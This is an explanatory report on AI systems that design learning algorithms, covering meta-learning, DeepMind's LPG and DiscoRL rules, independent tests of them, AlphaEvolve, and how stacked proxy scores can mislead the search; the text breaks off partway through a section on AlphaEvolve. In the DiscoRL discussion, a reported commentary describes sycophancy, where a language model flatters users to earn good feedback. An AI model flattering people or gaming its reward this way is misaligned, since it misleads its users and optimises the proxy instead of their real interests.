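# Automated design of learning algorithms by AI systems and the risk of proxy optimisation

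## What does it mean for an AI system to design a learning algorithm?

A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a machine-learning model's parameters, its internal numbers, in response to data or experience. People have written nearly all such procedures by hand. In automated algorithm design, a second AI system does part of that work. It searches for a better procedure, or writes one as computer code, and keeps the versions that score well in trials. Researchers also call the field meta-learning, learning to learn or algorithm discovery. Its products range from a single formula for adjusting parameters to complete training programs. The search optimises a score that never fully matches what people want, which is why the subject matters to AI safety as well as to engineering.

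In this report, the designer is the AI system that searches for or writes the learning algorithm, and the trained agent is the model that then learns using it.

### One rule and the choices inside it

Gradient descent is the familiar case. A loss function f turns the model's current parameters θ into one number that measures how badly the model is doing. The gradient, ∇f(θ), points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

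θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇f(θₜ)

Here α is the step size, or learning rate.

Before this line can run, somebody has to make several decisions. They must choose a loss, which for a classifier is a formula for how bad a wrong answer is. They must also choose an update rule, since the bare formula is only the simplest of its family. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) lists momentum, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam among the refinements that people have devised for deep learning. The step size has long been troublesome to choose. *Gradient descent revisited via an adaptive online learning rate* (2018) explains that gradient descent reaches the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) loss if the step size is well chosen, but that the loss jumps about and eventually diverges if it is too large. Somebody also fixes the order in which the model meets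 its data. If the model gathers its own data by acting, somebody decides how much it should explore, meaning how often it should try actions that do not currently look best. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) listed dozens of such hand-made building blocks and called the list very incomplete.

Exploration is part of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning where automated design of the update rule itself has gone furthest. An RL agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. At each step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Most RL algorithms also estimate a value, the return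 that the agent can expect from a given state onward, so that it can learn from an action before the episode ends. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) note in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that researchers found the rules for this learning manually over many years. These algorithms leave room for improvement. RL is prone to instability, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that it often borrows algorithms from other kinds of machine learning that fit it badly.

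### Two loops

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines an RL algorithm as a function that takes the states, actions and rewards collected so far and returns a policy. Because the algorithm is a function, a machine can search for a better one.

The search has two levels. The inner loop is one run in which a trained agent learns a task with a given algorithm. The outer loop is slower and changes the algorithm based on many such runs, to raise a number called the design score. The outer loop tries candidate algorithms on the design tasks. The finished algorithm is judged on held-out tasks, which the designer never saw. (The literature mostly calls these two sets "meta-train" and "meta-test", as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does.) *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues,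 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent writes loss functions for image classifiers and gets feedback from training runs on the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Its final loss function is then tested by training a classifier on a third collection, CIFAR-100.

As mathematics, the designer's problem is one optimisation wrapped around another:

η* = arg max over η of E[ S( A(η, M) ) ], with M drawn from the design tasks

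The symbol η stands for whatever defines the algorithm, which may be a single step size, the thousands of weights of a neural network that computes updates, or the text of a program. A(η, M) is the agent that algorithm η produces by training on task M, S is that agent's score, and E is the average over design tasks. Designing the algorithm means choosing the η whose agents have the highest average score on the design tasks.

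Someone still has to choose the score S, and that choice affects which learning algorithm results. In Beck and colleagues' formulation, S can count every episode of the agent's training or exclude the first K episodes as practice. Both options are reasonable, but excluding the first K episodes favours algorithms that take more risks early on, while counting every episode favours more cautious ones.

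The wrapping also means that the search takes a lot of compute, because every evaluation of η requires at least one training run. In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues cite meta-learning experiments that took thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Even *GREMLIN* (2026), a small-scale attempt to learn an RL rule, used 224.8 million steps of agent experience, compared with about 34 billion for the smaller of the DeepMind rules whose procedure it follows.

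### A worked example

A small example with two design tasks, each with one parameter θ, shows both loops. Loss A is ½θ² and loss B is 2θ², so their gradients are θ and 4θ. Every inner loop starts at θ = 10 and takes two steps of gradient descent. With a step size of 0.3, θ goes from 10 to 7 to 4.9 on A, for a final loss of 12.0, and from 10 to −2 to 0.4 on B, for a final loss of 0.32. The outer loop only tries four step sizes and scores each by the negative of the average final loss, so higher is better. Loss C, which is 4θ² with gradient 8θ, is held out of the search as a test task.

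| Step size | Final loss on A | Final loss on B | Design score | Final loss on held-out C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.8 | 25.9 | −29.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 12.0 | 0.32 | −6.2 | 1,537 |
| 0.4 | 6.5 | 25.9 | −16.2 | 9,370 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 200 | −101.6 | 32,400 |

The outer loop picks 0.3 by a wide margin. On C, however, a step size of 0.3 multiplies the parameter by −1.4 at each step, so the parameter goes from 10 to −14 to 19.6 and the loss rises from 400 to 1,537. A step size of 0.1, which ranked third of four on the design score, would have cut the loss to 0.64. If the held-out task had been θ², whose steepness lies between A and B, 0.3 would have looked fine, with the loss falling from 100 to about 2.6. How informative a held-out test is therefore depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the design tasks.

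The best step size also depends on the length of the inner loop. When each run takes ten steps instead of two, a step size of 0.4 beats 0.3 on the same design tasks, with an average loss of about 0.005 against 0.020. This is because settling the steep bowl at once matters most in a short run, but progress along the shallow bowl matters more in a long one.

The effect can be severe in real training. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied quadratic losses with noisy gradients, a common stand-in for neural-network training, and then neural networks themselves. Small steps immediately damp the noise in steep directions, which looks like quick progress, but they also slow progress in shallow directions, which becomes apparent only much later. Outer loops that scored runs of 100 steps chose learning rates too small by multiple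 orders of magnitude, and the resulting schedules did far worse than a hand-tuned fixed rate. The outer loops had ample time to optimise, so the failure came from scoring short runs rather than from weak search. The bias does no harm when the real task is also short, such as learning from a handful of examples.

### Tuning settings, adapting in context, and designing a rule

Engineers call picking a step size from a list hyperparameter tuning, and the mathematics does not cleanly separate it from designing a learning algorithm. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi et al., 2018) showed that hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning are the same nested problem. They differ in which result is kept. An engineer tuning hyperparameters for one task wants the trained model and has no further use for the setting that produced it. In meta-learning, the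 goal is to find the shared outer parameters, and the individual models are only a means of finding them. By that standard, the example above is a very small piece of algorithm design, since nobody wants the final values of θ.

A second difference is how much of the algorithm is open to change. A search over step sizes always yields a form of gradient descent, whereas a search over programs can produce a different kind of algorithm. In their 2026 paper, Goldie and colleagues use this difference to distinguish most automated machine learning, which fits human-designed solutions to new data, from algorithm discovery, which is supposed to produce new solutions. In practice, attempts at discovery can easily end up adjusting existing solutions. Goldie and colleagues report that on an earlier benchmark, MLGym-Bench, AI agents started from complete working code and ended up adjusting hyperparameters.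 In the 2025 comparison, one of the more successful optimisers proposed by a language model was very close to Adam, the human-made optimiser from which its search had begun, with a learning rate tuned separately for each environment.

Adapting in context is different. A chatbot can learn a format from three examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers can train for this ability deliberately, and *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual method. An outer loop trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on many problems that each require learning. After this training, the network can learn through changes in its activations, even with its weights frozen. Here too, an outer loop has produced a learning procedure, and Beck and colleagues count it as meta-learning. But the procedure is part of one network, and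 researchers can't extract it to train a different model. Beck and colleagues also warn that it may fail on tasks outside the range used in training.

A designed update rule is portable, so it can be tested by freezing it and checking whether a new agent learns from scratch under it. *GREMLIN* runs this test with new agents that train for 4 million interactions under the frozen rule. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) separates the rule from the agent in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Its frozen network takes an agent's own experience and payoffs in a repeated game as input, and after each match it updates the parameters of a second, smaller network that plays the game.

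### Three ways to search

Designers search in three main ways:

- Gradients through learning: if every step of the inner loop is differentiable, calculus gives the effect of a small change in η on the final score, and the outer loop moves η in the direction that helps (researchers call this quantity a meta-gradient).
- Evolution: the outer loop keeps a population of candidate algorithms, copies the better ones with random changes, and drops the rest.
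- Language-model agents: a language model writes a new algorithm as code, runs the experiment, reads the result and writes another.

In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared versions of all three on RL algorithms. The approaches differ greatly in how much evaluation they need. An earlier evolutionary search over symbolic programs needed 30,000 evaluations in a single run to find Lion, a well-known optimiser, whereas language-model searches typically evaluate tens of candidates. For a simple optimiser with a few familiar inputs, the language model's proposals performed best by far, both on the tasks used for design and in new environments. On OPEN, an optimiser with about twenty inputs, many of them unusual, the language model failed badly when it had to start from plain gradient descent, and many of its programs crashed. Neural networks trained directly by an outer loop could use all the inputs,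 but they needed far more experience, and people can hardly interpret how they work.

The comparison needs some discounting, since Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the cost, and their language model, o3-mini, is much weaker than current models. Their observation that success has no single measure is more durable. They recorded performance on the design tasks and on new ones, the amount of experience used, running time during the search and in use, and readability, and no method was best on every measure.

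### From a 1987 thesis to working systems

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a small number of fixed algorithms could never capture learning. He proposed that a system should work both on solving each problem and on improving its strategies for solving it, and that the process of improvement could itself be improved. In later slides, Schmidhuber (2017) described the method as genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, applied recursively to itself, and called the thesis the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI. In the thesis itself, however, he conceded that the machines of the day were clearly too weak for the self-reference he described, and he offered the work as inspiration more than as practical guidance.

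Researchers narrowed the problem in the 1990s. Andrychowicz and colleagues recount that Schmidhuber went on to study networks that modify their own weights, a very general approach whose learning rules proved very difficult to train, while Yoshua Bengio and co-workers learned simple update rules with only a few parameters.

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the term −α∇f(θ) with the output of a small recurrent network. The network had two layers of 20 units. It took in the gradient for one parameter and output the change to that parameter, and copies with the same weights handled the other parameters. The outer loop trained it by gradient descent, hence the title. On new ten-dimensional quadratic losses, it clearly beat four standard optimisers, each with a carefully tuned learning rate. It also beat them at training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and kept its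 lead when runs lasted 200 steps instead of the 100 it had trained for. The learned optimiser still worked when the digit network had twice as many hidden units or a second layer. But when the researchers swapped the digit network's sigmoid activation function for ReLU, another standard one, it stopped working, so this more capable system had the same problem as the step size of 0.3.

Clune turned such results into a research programme. He proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. He argued from the history of computer vision, where people first wrote the whole system by hand, then designed the features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 got better results by letting it learn everything. Clune expected the same to happen to the machinery of learning. He also argued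 that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, had already produced the human mind in this way, though with an amount of computation he called unfathomable. He thought this approach was more likely than designing AI by hand to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain. He also expected it to produce a complex machine whose inner workings people would not understand.

An AI system that designs a learning algorithm still depends on human design work. Beck and colleagues observe that meta-learning shifts this work from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and choosing the form the algorithm may take. That form limits which algorithms a search can find.

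In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to make the limits on the search as loose as possible. Each candidate was a program with three parts, Setup, Predict and Learn, which all began empty. The search could fill them using 65 operations, chosen because people typically learn them by high-school level; derivatives were not included. In every cycle, the system picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a random mutation, and deleted the oldest program in the population. Good programs were so rare, as few as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task, that random search failed. The evolutionary search found two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in such networks, which had taken human researchers decades to develop. Further search on image tasks produced programs that outperformed those networks by using techniques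 experts would recognise, such as normalised gradients and averaged weights. When data was scarce, the programs evolved something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not memorise the data.

*AutoML-Zero* also carefully separates the tasks used at each stage. Real and colleagues used one set of tasks for the search and a second to choose among the best candidates. They ran the final comparison on CIFAR-10 images that neither stage had used, and then on three other image datasets.

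The same year, Oh and colleagues used an outer loop to discover an entire RL update rule, including what the agent should predict about its future. The rule was discovered using only toy environments, but it still reached what they called non-trivial performance on Atari games. Two later DeepMind systems, DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve, continued this work. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) present DiscoRL, an RL rule, as better than many human-designed ones. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes algorithms for games with hidden information that were designed by AlphaEvolve, a language-model coding agent.

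### The layers of proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of what people want. Ordinary training has at least one. Automated design stacks several, each resting on the one before:

1. The task's reward. A game's points stand in for playing well, and a classifier's loss for being right about images in general. The trained agent learns from this number alone.
2. The design score. It stands in for the quality of the algorithm, and cost keeps it crude. Wu and colleagues' 100-step runs replaced full-length training. Real and colleagues searched on images compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers, where the originals had 3,072.
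3. The benchmark. A set of tests stands in for all the uses that people might make of the finished algorithm. Goldie and colleagues complain in their 2026 paper that existing benchmarks generally score an algorithm on the same problems the AI agent developed it for. In their own trials algorithms often did worse on held-out tasks.
4. Human approval. Someone looks at the result and accepts it, and that judgement stands in for the algorithm's being good and safe to use. A person can read a short program line by line. For a rule that consists of neural-network weights, the approver has little to go on except the benchmark.

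## How did DeepMind's system discover a reinforcement learning rule, and how good is it?

DiscoRL is a reinforcement learning rule in the form of a neural network, which replaces the usual hand-written loss function. A Google DeepMind team found it through a search over the experience of many learning agents and reported it in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The team discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a broader set of 103 environments.

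### The Learned Policy Gradient

The design goes back to the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which Oh and colleagues built in 2020. Earlier attempts to learn an RL rule had kept the usual value estimate (the value function), but LPG dropped it. Each agent produced a policy and, for every state, a vector y of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning.

The rule was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and it read the agent's recent experience backwards, from the last step to the first. At each step it took in the reward, whether the episode had ended, the discount factor, the probability that the agent had given to its chosen action, and the vector y for the current state and the next one. It returned a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ. The agent then moved its parameters θ in this direction:

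Δθ ∝ E[ π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − α_y ∇ KL( y(s) ‖ ŷ ) ]

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second pulls y towards ŷ, with a weight α_y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. At the start of the search, ŷ is noise and y has no effect on what the agent does. The search is hard because the predictions start to matter only once the LSTM sets targets for y that it can use later as inputs.

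The rule takes only rewards, probabilities and predictions as input, not the agent's observations, so it can train an agent in a maze or one that looks at a screen.

The design tasks were tiny, with five variants of each of three types: grid worlds with fixed objects, grid worlds with randomly placed objects, and chains in which the first action decides a reward that arrives only at the end. Even on these tasks, the search was unstable and needed penalties on overconfident policies and predictions, penalties on large targets, and a separate mechanism that chose the learning rate for each environment.

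On most of these tasks LPG beat A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard human-designed algorithm. A variant that kept an ordinary value function and learned only how to change the policy did much worse than the full LPG. On Atari, LPG agents beat human scores in 14 games, but LPG still did worse than A2C overall. Its Atari results improved quickly as the team added toy environments, and the delayed-reward chains helped a great deal. These gains suggest that it is worth trying many more environments, and harder ones.

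### What the DiscoRL network reads and returns

DiscoRL keeps the backward-reading LSTM and enlarges almost everything around it. The agent now has five outputs, described in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), one reader's detailed summary of the *Nature* paper. The sizes below come from *disco-torch*, a community version of Disco103 for the PyTorch programming library.

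| Agent output | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| π(s) | Probability of each action in state s | Fixed |
| q(s, a) | Return expected after action a, as a distribution over 601 levels | Fixed |
| p(s, a) | The agent's own policy one step after action a | Fixed |
| y(s) | 600 numbers for the state | Left to the search |
| z(s, a) | 600 numbers for each possible action | Left to the search |

The meta-network, as the team calls the rule, reads a short stretch of experience: the agent's outputs at each step, the rewards, and any episode endings. It returns targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent trains to reduce its distance from them:

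L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

D is again a KL-type distance. L_aux trains q and p, whose meanings people chose in advance. The target for q comes from Retrace, a human-designed method from 2016, according to an independent audit of Disco103 in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026). So DiscoRL is in one respect less radical than its predecessor, LPG, which had no value function. The DeepMind team put one back, alongside the invented predictions.

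In other respects, DiscoRL has more freedom than LPG. LPG returns a single number for the action the agent took, while DiscoRL returns a target distribution over actions. The team argues that a network that returns targets can express strictly more rules than one that returns a single loss value, because a target can use the agent's later predictions and can change policy and predictions together.

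The rule also has a second, slower memory, a recurrent network of 128 units that runs through the agent's whole training. This network takes in averages over each batch of experience and scales the signals inside the main LSTM, so the rule can update an agent differently depending on how its training has gone so far. Including this network, the rule has about 754,000 parameters.

The layout works for any number of actions because the same small filters process every action. Such a rule should also treat actions the same way however they are labelled. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* enforces this directly in its two-action games by applying its rule a second time with the actions relabelled and averaging the outputs.

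### How the search improves the rule

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its update rule is random at first. The search improves the rule by following the meta-gradient of the return earned by agents trained with it.

For example, suppose an agent chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the meta-network returns target probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence between target and policy is 0.19. The agent then takes one gradient step on the two numbers it converts into probabilities, using a step size of 1. Its policy moves to about 0.65 and 0.35, and the divergence falls to 0.06.

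If the first action pays a reward of 1 and the second pays nothing, the agent's expected reward is now 0.646. With a target of 0.81 instead of 0.80, it would have been 0.650. Raising the target for the first action therefore increases the expected reward, and the system uses the chain rule to work out how to change the weights that produced the target.

If a second agent is in an environment that rewards the second action, its slope has the opposite sign. Averaged over the two agents, favouring the first action gains nothing. The changes that help both agents make the target depend on the rewards the meta-network has received as input. A varied population of environments therefore pushes the search towards a rule that learns from experience rather than one that memorises good actions.

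In general form, with η for the weights of the meta-network and J for the return:

∇_η J(η) ≈ E[ (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J(θ)) ]

The factor ∇_θ J describes how an agent's return depends on its parameters, which ordinary RL methods can estimate. The factor ∇_η θ describes how those parameters depend on the rule. Calculating it takes a lot of computation because the parameters result from a long chain of updates that all used the rule. DiscoRL, like LPG, follows the chain back through only a limited window of updates, so it may still have some of the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found.

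Even a short window takes a lot of memory, because the standard calculation stores the intermediate results of every update in it. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reduced both memory use and running time in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. The calculation repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's loss. Because this matrix is symmetric, the program can multiply from either side, and one of the two orders avoids storing the activations of the inner gradient calculation. In a representative set-up, the change cut active memory by up to 95% and running time by 25%. The standard software did not make this change automatically. DiscoRL relies on it, together with other techniques such as recomputing some results instead of storing them.

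The Disco57 search ran 128 agents in parallel and the Disco103 search ran 206. The agents in each search shared one meta-network. According to *GREMLIN*, each DiscoRL agent ran for between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The rule therefore had to work on new agents as well as experienced ones.

### Results on the benchmarks

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports that Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari games. Because these games keep score in very different units, researchers usually rescale each one so that random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results. Disco57 scored higher than the published human-designed rules in the comparison, including strong actor-critic methods like A2C's successors and strong model-based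 methods, which learn to predict the environment. It also used running time more efficiently than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

The 13.86 figure is an interquartile mean, so it leaves out the games on which the rule does worst. More importantly, Disco57 was designed using the same 57 games, so the figure measures how well the search could fit a rule to Atari. The evidence that the rule is general comes from the other benchmarks.

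| Benchmark | Design tasks for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari (57 games) | Both rules | Disco57 13.86; Disco103 about the same |
| ProcGen (16 games with generated levels) | Disco103 | Disco57 beat published methods without having seen the games |
| DMLab-30 (30 first-person 3D tasks) | Disco103 | Disco103 ahead of Disco57 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | Neither | Disco57 competitive; Disco103 at human level |
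| NetHack (a dungeon game) | Neither | Disco57 third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Neither | Disco103 close to MuZero |

The ProcGen result is the most impressive of these because the team ran the search entirely on Atari, froze the rule, and then used it to train new agents on games that look and play differently. The NetHack entry did not use the hand-written subtasks and extra rewards that people often add for that game. Oh and colleagues report that the 2025 rule still works when it trains agents with many more parameters, and on much more data, than any agent in the search.

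Disco57 did slightly worse than MuZero on Sokoban, ranked behind two entries on NetHack, and was only competitive on Crafter. Adding 46 environments to the search barely changed the Atari result. Nearly all the original evidence comes from games with a fixed list of actions, so we can infer little from it about robots, where actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint.

Disco103 did better than Disco57 on every benchmark in the main comparison except Atari. The team concludes that performance rises with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments used for discovery, and with the total amount of experience. This is consistent with LPG, which improved as the number of its toy environments grew. But comparing Disco57 with Disco103 can't by itself separate the causes, because Disco103's broader search also used nearly twice the compute. Disco57 took 1,024 TPUv3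 cores for 64 hours, or about 65,500 core-hours, and Disco103 took 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 122,900.

DeepMind's system found its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as three ordinary full-length experiments on each game. A human research programme on a new algorithm can easily use more than that, but few groups outside large companies can get a thousand TPU cores for days.

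Using the finished rule takes far less computation than discovering it. The network is frozen, so there is no need to differentiate through it, and each update requires an extra pass through a small network. In Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, *disco-torch* reaches perfect play after 400 updates, or about 23,000 steps of experience, which matches the original implementation. The agent improves unevenly, catching 18% of balls after 250 updates and 95% after 350.

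### What the invented predictions contain

LPG's predictions, y, had no preset meaning but turned out to resemble the value estimates people had already invented. Oh and colleagues held an agent's policy fixed in a grid world and let the rule update only y. Some of the numbers in y rose near rewarding squares, and the increases spread to neighbouring squares, much as true values do. A small network could recover the true values from y almost as well as from a standard value estimate. It could also recover values for shorter horizons from y, but not from the standard estimate, which is a single number. From two different random starting points, y converged to nearly the same predictions, although this was not mathematically guaranteed.

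DiscoRL's predictions often spike shortly before important events such as large rewards. They also carry information about the future entropy of the agent's policy, or how undecided the agent will be about its actions, and they respond to different parts of the screen than the policy and value estimate do. A plausible reason for the difference is that q already covers the value, so y and z can represent something else.

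The rule uses predictions for later steps to set the targets for the current step. When the team disturbed those predictions, the targets changed strongly. DiscoRL therefore uses a form of bootstrapping, in which an agent learns from its own later estimates before the final outcome is known. Bootstrapping also emerged in LPG. It remains unknown what each of the 600 numbers represents.

This analysis covers Disco57. Luo's audit examined Disco103's slow memory, which persists through an agent's training. Luo multiplied all rewards in Catch by a constant and checked whether agents still learned to play well. With the memory intact, they did so with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they did so only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory evidently helps the rule handle very small rewards, at least in Catch. In a simplified version of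 Breakout, resetting the memory did not narrow the range of multipliers that worked.

Luo also transplanted memories between agents. An agent with rewards scaled down to 0.001 received the memory of an agent trained with rewards scaled up to 1,000. When the memory could keep changing, the new agent reached a normalised score of 0.53. When Luo restored the transplanted memory after every update, the score was 0.02. A memory from an agent with the same reward scale gave a score of 0.93, even when held fixed.

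### Independent tests in 2026

DeepMind published the code and weights of Disco103, so other researchers could test the rule and the procedure behind it. *GREMLIN* comes closest to an independent rerun of the discovery. Its design tasks were 16 games made of random neural networks, with one network determining how the state changed and others determining the rewards. The search began with random weights and used about 616 GPU-hours.

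The procedure worked. The resulting rule beat its own untrained starting point on all 26 games in the study, and on four generated games outside the search it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm from 2015. It was still no match for DQN on tasks made by people. The study tested Disco103 on the same six tasks, with five new agents per method and 4 million steps each:

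| Task | GREMLIN's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, a decade-old algorithm, had the higher average on four tasks and Disco103, a state-of-the-art rule, on two, though the difference on Seaquest is small compared with the spread between agents. The conditions were far from those in which DeepMind discovered and tested Disco103. The agents were small, received the game's memory or a short list of numbers instead of images, and had a fiftieth of the experience used in the published Atari evaluation. The results suggest that Disco103's advantage does not automatically carry over to small agents trained on little experience, which is where many people would want to use it.

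Luo's comparisons on simple tasks are also mixed. In a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 earned 0.94 of the best possible reward rate on a normalised scale, compared with 0.77 for DQN. On a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. Users also have to choose the learning rate themselves. On a larger Catch board, a lower rate raised Disco103's final score from 0.974 to 0.995, but the agents needed nearly four times as much experience to get near their final level.

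One of Luo's results shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. When the controls in Catch were reversed halfway through training, Disco103 led DQN by an average of 0.52 on the normalised score. Its apparent advantage in adapting came largely from discarding old data sooner. DQN was learning from a store of up to 100,000 past moves, most of them recorded under the old controls. With a store of 28,672 moves, the same capacity as Disco103's, DQN led by 0.09, and its lead grew to 0.32 when Luo emptied its store at the moment of the switch. When the reward moved and the controls stayed the same, Disco103 kept a small lead of 0.07 at equal capacity.

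Luo also tried Disco103 on full Atari Pong with a limited budget, and none of the 30 agents learned to play. After a million steps, the first layer of the probed network no longer responded to any of 18 test images. That suggests a fault in the visual network or the training set-up, so the failed runs are weak evidence against the rule.

Neither DeepMind search included other learning agents. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on cooperative tasks with a partner that was learning at the same time, and compared it with MAPPO, a method humans designed for such tasks. In a short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when the researchers paired the trained Disco103 agent with the untrained version of its partner, it did 0.12 worse than it had before training, a decline that the partner's learning had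 hidden. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

Disco103's best result came in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, and they kept bumping into the unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. This is some evidence that the rule is general, because DeepMind had not designed it for this use, but the result comes from only one small kitchen.

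### How much of the design was automated?

Oh and colleagues end their 2025 paper by suggesting that automated methods, which scale with data and compute, may come to lead the design of RL algorithms. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI that develops its own algorithms* (2025), Joel Lehman, a researcher at Lila Sciences and the University of Oxford, thought such a future probable and was impressed that the rule worked on unfamiliar tasks. But Lehman did not think the result brought AI close to improving itself without human guidance.

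According to Lehman, the main conceptual advance was the search space, the set of rules that the meta-network can express. People had to make it wide enough to contain new algorithms and smooth enough for a gradient to find them. A truly different conception of reinforcement learning lies outside that space, and finding it would take new human insight. The system's design supports this view. People decided that an agent should have y and z vectors, learn by matching targets, and also estimate values by Retrace. The search determined what the vectors mean and how the targets depend on experience.

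The progress made in the five years between LPG and DiscoRL can support either side. Discovered rules went from trailing A2C to beating the best published rules on Atari, partly because of more environments and compute. But people also redesigned the outputs and added the value estimate and the slow memory. The evidence for scaling supports DeepMind's researchers on the narrower claim that once people have fixed the form of a rule, a large search can fill it in better than people have managed by hand, but it does not show that a larger search would have found the form.

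People also choose the training environments, which shape the rule. In 2020, Oh and colleagues warned that a discovered algorithm could absorb unintended biases from these environments. *GREMLIN* may be a small example of this. Its generated games gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps, and agents trained with its rule were slow to learn Acrobot, where an agent must build up momentum for some time before its actions bring any benefit.

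Lehman also doubted that a meta-gradient search would keep producing innovations without limit. It improves one rule through a long series of small changes, each of which has to raise the measured return. It doesn't drop an approach and try an unrelated one, as a researcher might, or pursue many ideas at once, as a research community does.

The hardest problem Lehman raised is how to specify the reward. DiscoRL takes the reward as given and finds a rule that increases it faster. This is harmless in Atari, because the points are more or less the purpose of the game. For complex real-world tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward that reliably captures what people want. Lehman's example was sycophancy, where a language model flatters its users because flattery earns good feedback. A better learning rule would not correct such a reward, and it might teach the model to flatter more efficiently.

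Lehman also mentioned other ways to search. Evolutionary methods resemble the process that produced human learning, but they need a lot of computation. Language models that write code could explore possible algorithms more as human researchers do, and Lehman thought most of the field favoured this approach.

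## How do language models invent learning algorithms by writing code?

Where DiscoRL's search adjusted the weights of a network, a language model can rewrite a learning algorithm's source code. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind coding agent, combines a language model with evolution in a loop of six steps:

1. Researchers write a seed program, which has to run but need not be good, and an evaluator, which tests any candidate and returns a score.
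2. The system picks a parent from its population, a database of earlier programs, and favours those that scored well.
3. The language model receives the parent's code, some other successful programs and an instruction, and replies with edits.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other software.
5. The evaluator scores the result.
6. The new program joins the population with its score and may become a parent itself.

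For *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) built their own system on AlphaEvolve. It keeps its programs varied by dividing the population into groups called islands. If programs have several scores, it also chooses at random which score will decide the next parent.

The third step is the main difference from older evolutionary searches such as AutoML-Zero, which mutated programs at random. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) argues that random edits work poorly on RL code because the parts of a training program are so interdependent that a small change to one can break another. A language model can change several parts at once and keep them consistent.

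### AlphaEvolve's algorithms for games with hidden information

In February 2026, researchers used AlphaEvolve to redesign two families of algorithms for games such as poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. The goal was to reach a low exploitability quickly. Exploitability measures how much players could gain by switching to the best possible reply to everyone else. Li and colleagues give the formula for n players:

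e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

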